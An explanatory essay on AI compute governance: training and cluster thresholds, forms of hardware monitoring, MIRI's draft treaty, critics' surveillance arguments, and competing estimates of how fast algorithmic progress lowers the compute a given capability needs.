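# Can compute monitoring stay confined to large training clusters?

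## What compute monitoring is and how it measures size

Compute monitoring means keeping track of the hardware that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models, and of what people do with it. "Compute" means computing power, either the chips or the amount of calculation they perform. Governments took an interest because AI models have tended to become more capable as developers use more compute, and because the chips are expensive physical objects that somebody has to buy, house and power. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, identifies a US executive order of October 2023 as the first government rule to specify an amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act followed in 2024. Researchers have since drafted much stricter schemes, including a treaty that would ban large training runs.

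Many of these proposals include the assurance that authorities need to watch only a few very large computing clusters and can leave ordinary users and small firms alone. We can call this the confinement claim. Whether it holds depends largely on how much computation a worrying model takes, how many chips can supply it, and how long they need.

### Training a model and running it

A current AI model is a network made up of a very large number of numerical values called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds the model data, measures how wrong its predictions are and adjusts the parameters. The longest stage is usually pre-training, which uses huge general datasets. Post-training then adapts the model using, for instance, sample answers of good quality, human ratings or problems whose solutions a program can check. Inference is running the trained model to get outputs.

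The basic unit for all three is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, and inference takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token the model reads or writes. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Writing a 1,000-token answer with that model takes about 2 × 10^11 × 10^3, or 2 × 10^14 FLOP, so training takes about 30 billion times as much compute as writing the answer.

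Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre AI chip from 2022 to 2025, has a rated speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second. At half that speed, one H100 would need nearly 400 years to train the model in the example, and 5,000 would need four weeks. One chip can do the arithmetic for the answer in well under a second, but memory is a tighter limit. The model's parameters fill about 100 gigabytes when stored at one byte each, and an H100 holds 80, so it takes two chips to hold the model.

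Training chips also split the data or the model between them and must constantly combine their results, so developers normally place them close together and connect them with very fast links. Copies of a trained model don't need to exchange data. Each request can use its own copy, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes, and that copy can run on hardware separate from the training cluster.

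Over a popular model's life, however, inference can use several orders of magnitude more compute than training, according to the same article. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve users and the other half for research and training. So large clusters exist for both inference and training, while small ones can do inference but not much training.

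Whether to count post-training compute is a harder question. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put it at around 1% of pre-training compute in the usual case and 14% in the highest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Yet they cite estimates that post-training improvements can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They would leave post-training out of the official count, partly because many firms adapt the same base model and each would have to measure again. The EU's AI Act suggests counting it. The 1% figure dates from before developers began using large amounts of compute on reinforcement learning for "reasoning" models, and is probably too low for the newest ones.

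### From chips to FLOP

FLOP measures an amount of work. FLOP/s, operations per second, measures how fast a chip or cluster can do it. The two relate as distance does to speed, and the notation invites confusion, since writers often use "FLOPs" for either. The conversion is:

total FLOP = number of chips × rated speed per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

The third term accounts for the time chips spend waiting for data or for each other. Half is a fairly optimistic figure for a real training run.

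Colossus 1, the data centre that Elon Musk's AI company launched in 2024, is an example of a large cluster. By Epoch AI's count, it had the capacity of 100,000 H100s that September. Its rated speed was therefore 100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14, or 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At half that speed, it did about 5 × 10^19 useful operations per second and could reach 10^26 FLOP in about two million seconds, or 23 days. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that a run of that size would cost $70–100 million. Colossus 1 is no longer exceptional. The record for a single site has doubled about every seven months since its launch, and the largest site in November 2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, could draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's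 *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

A small cluster of 16 H100s has a combined rated speed of 16 × 9.9 × 10^14, or about 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Running continuously at that speed, it would take 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years, to reach 10^24 FLOP, and about 200 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

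The two-year figure assumes full rated speed, which no real run achieves. However, the 990 trillion figure is for 16-bit numbers, and an H100 works about twice as fast on less precise 8-bit numbers, which developers now use for some training. At half the 8-bit rated speed, the run would still take two years. Using 8-bit numbers would also cut the Colossus figure from 23 days to about 12. Estimates of how long a cluster needs therefore vary by a factor of about two depending on the number format.

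Two further units account for differences between chips. One, the H100-equivalent, is the capacity of one H100, whatever chips supply it. The unit is still used even though Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips brought in most of its AI chip revenue by mid-2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, and OpenAI was using about 1.7 million of them. An H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which outlines a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. By that estimate, sixteen H100s match about 50 to 160 ordinary PCs.

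US export rules use total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. For an H100 that is 990 × 16, or 15,840. In 8-bit arithmetic the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the score stays the same, and an exporter gains nothing by quoting one format over another. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the US agency that licenses chip exports, drew one of its lines at a TPP of 21,000: chips below it that also met a limit on memory speed became eligible for case-by-case review for sale to China. (The number 15,840 turns up twice in this field, as the TPP of one H100 and as the speed of sixteen H100s in trillions of FLOP/s. That is only because the chip count and the bit length both happen to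 be 16.)

### Two kinds of threshold

A training threshold is an amount of compute used in one training run, measured in FLOP, above which duties or bans apply. A cluster threshold is an amount of hardware in one place or network, measured in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents, above which the owner must report it, register it or accept monitoring.

The 2023 executive order (Federal Register, 2023) set thresholds for both training runs and clusters. The training threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The cluster threshold was 10^20 operations per second, for machines in a single data centre with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in 2025.

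The cluster threshold used theoretical maximum speed, so the "share achieved" term drops out. About 101,000 H100s would have reached the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic. The order's definition didn't specify a number format, and in 8-bit arithmetic half as many chips would have been enough.

The two thresholds apply to different people. An owner of 10,000 H100s would have been at a tenth of the cluster threshold, but could have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP in under eight months by running them at half speed. That owner would have owed the government a report on the model but none on the hardware. The owner of 150,000 H100s that only answered customers' questions would have owed a report on the hardware but none on a model. Heim and Koessler point out that a cluster threshold applies to possessing equipment, which can run models as well as train them.

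The thresholds for cluster size and training compute can also be set to support each other. MIRI's draft treaty, published in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those above 10^22, and bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. A cluster just under the size threshold could reach the monitored level in about a week but would need two years to reach the banned one. Limiting the speed of undeclared clusters therefore largely limits the total compute of their training runs, unless someone is willing to wait years or links several small clusters together.

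### Forms of monitoring

A threshold only determines who is covered. What the authority learns depends on the form of monitoring, and some forms intrude considerably more on a company's business than others.

Self-reporting is the lightest form of monitoring. Under the 2023 order, developers above the training threshold had to report their current and planned training, who held the model's parameters, how they protected them, and how the model performed in safety tests. The government learns only what developers know and choose to disclose, and self-reporting gives it no independent way to detect an undeclared run.

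Hardware registration tells the authority who holds how much computing capacity and where. The order called for reports of the existence, location and total computing power of each large cluster. Scher and colleagues also call for the type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips and how they connect, with an update at least every 90 days. Using the formula above, the authority can work out from such a register how much computation a site could do in a given time, but not what the site is doing.

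Many users of large clusters rent them, and customer identity checks record who those users are. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring foreign resellers of US cloud computing to record each foreign customer's name, address, contact details and means of payment, along with the IP address and time of each access. A companion rule was to require cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models. The Bureau of Industry and Security asks exporters for a list of remote users who are based in, or whose owners are based in, eight countries and territories, including China and Russia. Such records show an authority who is behind an account, but not what they compute unless the provider has to report that too.

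Location checks show whether chips are still at their recorded locations, but not what they are used for. They are mainly useful against smuggling. The treaty draft would require countries to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, wait for approval and let inspectors watch the transfer. A technical check would instead have the chip answer a signal from servers at known locations. Since the reply cannot travel faster than light, the response time sets a maximum distance between the chip and each server.

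Readings from the chips are the first form of monitoring on this list to show activity directly. Instruments outside the chip can measure its power draw, heat and network traffic, and mechanisms built into the chip could report on the work itself. Scher and colleagues want these readings mainly to distinguish training from inference, and would back them up by rerunning declared jobs to see whether the results match. Built-in mechanisms that could withstand a determined government don't exist yet, and the best guess in the draft is that they will take another two to five years to develop.

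Under the treaty draft, inspectors would have continuous on-site access to declared clusters. A developer planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would first have to hand over its training code and give supervised access to its data. This access would let the authority learn nearly everything about a project, including trade secrets and personal information in the data, so the draft requires logs of who looked at what and forbids inspectors from removing data or storage devices.

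The ranking is approximate. A power meter on a data centre's supply line is less intrusive than a full record of a customer's payments and log-ins, and a chip that reported every job in detail could reveal more than an occasional visit.

### Lowering and widening

Monitoring can grow in two ways, which arguments about "creeping" surveillance often fail to distinguish. Lowering means reducing the threshold at which an existing duty applies. The MIRI draft allows for this. Its cluster threshold might have to drop from 16 H100-equivalents to 8, and the head of its technical body could make an urgent change that took effect immediately and stood for thirty days before the governing council had to approve it. Widening means applying monitoring to new activities, products or people, whether or not the threshold changes. For example, a rule that covered only training large models would widen if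 it were extended to running them, as would a duty on data-centre owners if it were extended to their customers.

The difference matters for the confinement claim because the two changes affect different people. Lowering the threshold from 16 H100s to 8 adds owners of fairly expensive equipment (sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025). Widening the rules can reach someone with a single laptop, if the new duty concerns which models people run rather than how much hardware they have.

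A fixed threshold can also cover more developers over time without any change in the rules. Heim and Koessler observe that as chips get cheaper, less wealthy developers can afford training runs above the threshold and then have to comply. They take this as a reason to consider raising thresholds over time. Better training methods, however, are a reason to lower thresholds, because they reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability.

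## The argument that watching a few large clusters is enough

Supporters of the confinement claim accept that thresholds will have to move, but they argue that the list of firms and sites worth watching can stay short. They give four reasons. AI chips come from a few factories and sit in relatively few data centres. New dangerous capabilities appear first in the most expensive models. A threshold can be rough because it only selects models for closer study. It can also rise as the largest models grow.

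### Few factories and few owners

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the supply chain. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Only ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs to print the finest circuit patterns. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so new competitors are unlikely to appear quickly. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, which do most AI work. A regulator who wants to know where new AI chips go can therefore start with a very short list of sellers.

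Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 these chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule about them need not affect phones or office computers. Large clusters are also hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. An operator could still hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and finding the building doesn't reveal which models are trained there.

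Ownership has become more concentrated since then. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so a regulator could check their reports against those of the companies they rent from. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* held an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026, and some of the remainder is probably in large sites that Epoch AI hasn't mapped yet.

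Watching five leading developers would cover only about 38% of the AI compute in use, based on Epoch AI estimates that have wide margins of error. The median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence lab and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world total in operation at that time at roughly 16 million.

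However, even a small percentage of chips can provide a lot of computing power. One per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is 200,000, twice the capacity of Colossus 1 in September 2024. Running at half their rated 16-bit speed, that many could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. In *The Closing Window*, MIRI researcher Peter Barnett (2026) argues that having a large, easily tracked majority of chips is little reassurance if the untracked minority is enough for a dangerous training run.

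### The most expensive models come first

The second premise is that dangerous new abilities should be expected to appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from late 2024, is about the risks from abilities that models don't yet have but may soon gain, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon. The leading language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute. Models of similar size also tended to arrive in waves, so a government could put the threshold between one generation and the next, test everything above it, and raise it if the tests found nothing dangerous.

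Watching a few large clusters can be enough even though AI keeps getting cheaper. Sastry and colleagues distinguish a particular level of capability from the frontier, meaning the most capable models at any given time. Training a model as good as GPT-4 takes less compute every year, while training the best model of the year has taken more. The relevant developers therefore remain few and rich if the worry is about the newest models, but the number of people who could produce one particular ability keeps growing.

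Heim and Koessler connect training compute to risk through three correlations. More compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error goes with greater capability, and greater capability goes with greater risk. None of these is exact, and the last is especially loose because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk", though still the best one available before a model exists.

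Specialised models are the main exception. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Heim and Koessler doubt that a compute threshold suits such biological tools, because so many developers could afford to cross it. Cheap changes to an existing model are another exception. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used $200 and one graphics processor to strip the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model whose parameters Meta had published. They respond that these cases need other policies. That is reasonable, but it limits the premise to general-purpose models and new abilities.

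### A rough filter that rises with the frontier

Because compute is a crude measure, Heim and Koessler want it to trigger only modest duties, mainly notifying the regulator and testing the model. They want the test results to determine any lasting restrictions. The EU's AI Act works roughly this way. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", but the developer can try to show that it doesn't. Other laws use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires risk assessments from all online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

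Transformer also argues that without some filter, regulators would have to require dangerous-capability tests for every new model, which the largest companies could afford but many start-ups could not. With a filter, a false alarm means that a rich company has to run some unnecessary tests. A ban doesn't follow the filter with testing, so if the threshold is too low, harmless models never get built, and if it is too high, dangerous ones get built before anyone tests them.

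Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives the most confident version of the fourth premise. Belfield argues that international oversight "can focus on 5-10 of the biggest companies" and that governments should raise the threshold over time to keep it that way. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and Belfield thought a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP was possible by 2030. That run would use tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power, at a cumulative cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, which no university or start-up could raise. For comparison, the largest site on Epoch AI's list of planned data centres, Meta's Hyperion, should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. Belfield says the argument would be undermined if more compute stopped producing better models, if it were difficult to supply enough electricity to one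 place, if algorithms became much better, or if training were spread over many sites.

Sastry and colleagues would write the limit into policy. The first of their five safeguards excludes consumer-scale computing and non-AI chips from compute governance, and another is a review of thresholds at least once a year. They concede that ordinary hardware and worrying AI work may become harder to tell apart, perhaps because people learn to train models on many linked gaming computers. In that case, compute monitoring would still stop at the data centre, and governments, they write, "may need to rely more on tools beyond compute governance".

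That is advice to governments, and a later government could ignore it. Transformer leaves open whether thresholds should rise or fall in the long run, because its argument is only about catching dangerous abilities when they first emerge.

### The critics' argument

Critics argue that watching a few large clusters would not be enough in the long run. In July 2023, Jeremy Howard of the AI teaching group fast.ai published *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) in response to a proposal for standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. He argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model, any more than that of a general-purpose computer, so the only way to prevent misuse would be to stop people from having the full model. But people could train their own by pooling home computers over the internet, and gaming hardware at the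 time had more total capacity than AI hardware. The rules would therefore have to extend to every chip.

For support, Howard quoted Yonadav Shavit, who had proposed ways to verify what AI chips are doing. Shavit wrote that exhaustive enforcement in hardware "would require surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers", and considered this ethically unacceptable. Howard agreed that it was unacceptable but thought the proposed controls couldn't work without it. He concluded that "bombing data centers and global surveillance of all computers is the only way" to get the safety that the licensing proposal promised. He preferred to regulate harmful uses and protect sensitive equipment. He wrote that securing every benchtop DNA printer would be a big job, but a much smaller one than restricting all the world's computers.

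Matthew Barnett (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. (He is not the Peter Barnett of *The Closing Window*.) Using one estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, he suggested that about 10^24 FLOP should eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. That much compute cost about $1 million in 2023, and the price of computation had halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, falling prices would cancel the increase within about a decade. Better algorithms would lower the cost further, and stopping those would mean policing what researchers publish. He concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require "a global police state". He called this conclusion uncertain and left open whether a brief pause would be worthwhile.

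Two other critics are often grouped with them but make somewhat different arguments. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) predicted that a pause would become harder to enforce as training hardware got cheaper and smaller. That prediction assumes some countries would stay out of the pause. Her warning about "permanent global tyranny" instead concerns the world government she thought a global ban would need.

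Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, objected to state control over computing in general. *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023) examines proposals for global regulation of AI, and R Street's summary calls a worldwide regulatory authority "unwise and unlikely to work". After a Brookings webinar in September 2023, Thierer wrote that AI policy threatened to become an "all-out war on computation". His warning is about government power and doesn't depend on the claim that monitoring would have to widen step by step.

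Sastry and colleagues cite both Howard and Thierer and agree that central control over compute carries serious risks. They respond by proposing to exclude small-scale computing. This is a good answer to the claim that any compute rule leads to surveillance of laptops, since a duty to report a $100 million training run doesn't apply to laptops. It is less effective against Howard, who criticizes the attempt to guarantee that nobody can misuse a powerful model, because excluding small computers means giving up that guarantee.

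A second reply is that the critics' prediction is correct but less important than they suggest. *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 summary of the pause debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a ban that would cover the largest models and leave smaller ones alone. The post grants that technology will eventually reach the point "where you can train an AI on anything". Governments would then have to ban all computing, keep tightening the limits, or accept that advanced AI will arrive, but they might have gained a few decades first. This conflicts with Matthew Barnett's position less than it seems to, since his argument was about pauses longer than a few decades.

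Governments also might not introduce mass surveillance even if a permanent limit required it, since they could let the limit lapse. The critics' argument is therefore best read as a claim that once dangerous models become cheap to train, governments will have to choose between widening the monitoring and giving up on prevention.

### Two conditions for a training threshold

Peter Barnett favours preparing for restrictions on AI, but his August 2026 paper describes much the same mechanism as the critics do. He argues that a training threshold will work only if training advanced models requires large, monitored clusters and any model that someone can train below the threshold remains safe.

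The first condition fails if developers can hide a huge training run by linking many small clusters, each below the size that authorities watch, or by using enough smuggled chips. The second fails if better methods let developers train a dangerous model with less compute than the training threshold. A government can respond by lowering the threshold, but smaller clusters could then carry out runs that exceed it, which makes the first condition harder to meet as well. Peter Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics processor were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

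His definition of a dangerous model makes the second condition hard to meet. It includes models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could substantially help to build such a model, and models that somebody could modify into either kind. A model might pass every test on release and still count as dangerous if later fine-tuning could make it so.

Several of his suggested responses would widen monitoring. Governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters or reduce their maximum size. They could ask internet providers to look for traffic that suggests a distributed training run, which would involve people who own no AI chips. They could also try to keep the two conditions true by discouraging direct chip sales to small buyers, who would rent from large data centres instead, and by restricting research that makes training more efficient. They could enforce the research limits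 by keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work, in which case hardware monitoring might stay narrow partly because governments were also monitoring researchers.

### Early warning and prevention

Much of this disagreement comes from different aims. A government that wants early warning needs to see what the leading developers are doing. Peter Barnett's list of measures for this purpose includes whistleblower protection and mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and could extend to outside audits and resident inspectors. Nearly all of these measures would apply to only a handful of companies. Governments would also need to follow progress abroad, since the first dangerous model might come from another country.

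Early warning doesn't require either of the two conditions to last. Suppose a company discovers a dangerous ability in a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, and the compute needed for that ability then falls threefold a year, the slowest of the estimates that Peter Barnett cites. A little over six years later, the same ability would take 10^24 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could supply in two years. By then the government would have had several years to strengthen its defences or decide on stricter rules. There might be no warning, however, if the ability first appeared in a specialised model trained with little compute, or if a developer concealed what it had found.

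Ensuring that nobody secretly carries out a very large training run requires wider coverage. Belfield proposes that auditors of the largest data centres receive anonymised usage reports, and mentions a scheme that would challenge randomly chosen chips to respond, which would show whether a chip is busy but not what it is working on. Such checks would have to cover large sites even if none of the five leading developers used them, but they could still leave out small clusters.

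Preventing anyone from ever building a given capability is much harder, because the rules must also cover developers who could reproduce it years later with less hardware. Preventing anyone from running it is harder still. Peter Barnett puts the leading open-weight models at about one terabyte. Thirteen H100s have enough memory to hold that, and MIRI's draft would let people own sixteen without declaring them. Governments also can't easily prove to each other that they have deleted every copy of a model. Barnett therefore thinks a ban has to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. Nobody knows in advance which model will be the first dangerous one, so he wants governments to act well before the evidence is clear.

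## How better algorithms lower the compute a given capability needs

How long a training threshold stays useful depends largely on how fast developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although better training data count towards it as well as better methods. If a capability takes C FLOP today and efficiency improves g-fold a year, then after t years it takes

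C / g^t

If better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given capability by g each year, a capability that takes C FLOP now would fit within a smaller budget B after ln(C/B) / ln(g) years. At g = 3, a model that takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP now would take 3 × 10^25 next year and 10^25 the year after.

Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave undeclared has 16 H100s, which could do about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year at full rated speed, or 1/200 of the original run. At half speed, which is more realistic, they could do 1/400.

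| Efficiency gain per year (g) | Years until the capability fits, at full speed | Years until it fits, at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 60 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Running the chips at half speed adds about seven and a half months to the wait at g = 3 and two months at g = 60, so the assumed speed matters far less than g. Training in 8-bit numbers would roughly cancel this delay. In every case, the run then takes another year.

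A government could try to keep up by lowering the cluster threshold at the same rate. Starting from 16 H100s, the threshold would fall to a single H100 after two and a half years at g = 3, or after 14 months at g = 10. If one H100 is equivalent to 3 to 10 ordinary PCs, as MIRI estimates, the threshold would reach home computers after about three and a half to four and a half years at g = 3. Whether monitoring can stay confined to large clusters therefore depends heavily on g, and published estimates of g differ by a factor of twenty.

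### Estimates of the annual rate

Most writers quote a figure from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper in which Anson Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation relating a model's performance to its size, training data and date. According to the summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, which people usually round to three. The estimate leaves out post-training, and its data end before developers began training reasoning models.

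Aaron Scher, who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, looked at more recent models in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score level, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope shows how fast the compute requirement fell. The median was a 16-fold drop per year, and an average weighted toward the levels Scher trusted most was about 60-fold. Scher expected a 20-fold drop over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

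Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a figure in between. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale for 179 models and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much additional compute helps and b is the quality of the methods and data. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But the value of k came from only twelve models, in three generations of Meta's Llama family. Using Llama 2 alone gives about 4-fold a year and using Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20-fold. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

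In February 2026 Ho reviewed all this work for Epoch AI and gave a best guess that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The guess covers both pre-training and post-training. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and warned that the guess might change from day to day.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The 2024 study measured only pre-training, while Scher's benchmark scores also reflect post-training. This includes reasoning methods, which, according to Ho's review, improve some benchmark scores as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, which none of these figures count. Scher included models trained on the outputs of larger ones, while Ho and colleagues tried to exclude them in 2025 because their training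 compute understates the total compute needed to produce them. Scher's choice seems better for a regulator, who needs to know when someone with a small cluster will catch up, since that person can use whatever larger models are available.

Scher's method is also more fragile, because each line passes through only a handful of models. At one score level, it gave a rate of 30,000-fold a year. Ho's review notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over a year, that would be a 240-million-fold improvement, but it is more likely that Grok 4 was inefficient. Many developers also keep their training compute secret, and some tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

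The statistical approach has a different weakness, which is that the 2024 study assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and Ho concedes that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the study's 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the 2024 study beside two other figures near threefold. One is a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The other is an estimate of about threefold from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), but it concerns the cost of running models, so it is weak evidence of how much compute is needed to train them.

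Some evidence points to slower progress. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 and estimated the best score that models could achieve with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, the limits estimated from older models still described newer ones well. The limit kept rising only in mathematical reasoning. These results are hard to reconcile with efficiency improving 60-fold a year across the board. Ho's review includes a simpler comparison. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 had five years earlier, but it scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Combined with the usual relationship between compute and scores, this suggests that efficiency improves 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

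A rate of several-fold a year therefore has reasonable support, and 60-fold has much less. The rate could change if AI systems take over more of the research. Ho thinks runaway acceleration is possible but is inclined to doubt it, partly because many improvements seem to help only in larger training runs.

### Improvements that help large runs most

Under the formula, an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the period up to 2023. Most helped only a little, and their benefits overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving over an older design, but the combined saving was 7.9-fold. Even after adding other research's estimates for better data and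 other changes they hadn't tested, they estimated a total saving of less than 100-fold for small models, whereas the 2024 study implied 22,000-fold over the same period.

They found that much of the missing gain came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Suppose that as compute C grows, the avoidable part of a model's error shrinks in proportion to C^(−α) under the old method and C^(−β) under the new one, with β larger than α. To match an old run of size C, the new method needs compute proportional to C^(α/β), so the saving grows in proportion to C^(1−α/β). If α and β are equal, the saving is the same at every size.

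Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the budgets of notable models in 2023, and estimated that the early Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and amount of data, which also matters more in large runs, reduced it by a further factor of 3.7. The two changes made up 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

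The historical rate may therefore overstate g for a threshold. Part of the measured progress came from developers moving to larger runs, where their existing methods saved more compute. That doesn't reduce the compute a fixed capability needs. A new method reduces it once, and any further reduction requires another new method or better data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses figures from an earlier version of the same research, calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months if compute grew as it did historically, but every 13 months if compute stayed at 10^18 FLOP. At the slower rate, about 1.9-fold a year, the capability in the worked example would take more than eight years to fit on 16 H100s. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training runs would hold up better than its designers assumed and would depend less on restricting research.

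Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, found an even slower rate in small runs. They trained models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and newer methods by a factor of 3.7. Together, they improved efficiency only 1.57-fold a year, which would lengthen the wait in the worked example to nearly 12 years.

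However, these experiments were tiny. Sixteen H100s at half speed can do 10^19 FLOP in about 20 minutes. In a year at full speed, they can do nearly 40 times the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP at which Gundlach and colleagues estimated savings in the thousands. A cluster that counts as small under MIRI's treaty is thus large enough to benefit from nearly all the innovations Gundlach and colleagues studied. It would fall behind only on future methods that start to help in still larger runs, and nobody knows how many of those there will be. The savings at 10^22 FLOP are also an extrapolation. Ho notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues didn't test post-training at all.

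Researchers also disagree about whether a cap on compute would slow algorithmic research. Gundlach and colleagues think it might, since a method whose benefits appear only in large runs can look useless in a small one. Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, is more doubtful. He catalogued 36 innovations in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the hardware used for the paper that introduced each one. A limit of eight H100s per research group would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. The Transformer, by far the most valuable innovation in Gundlach and colleagues' accounting, came from experiments on eight older chips whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's.

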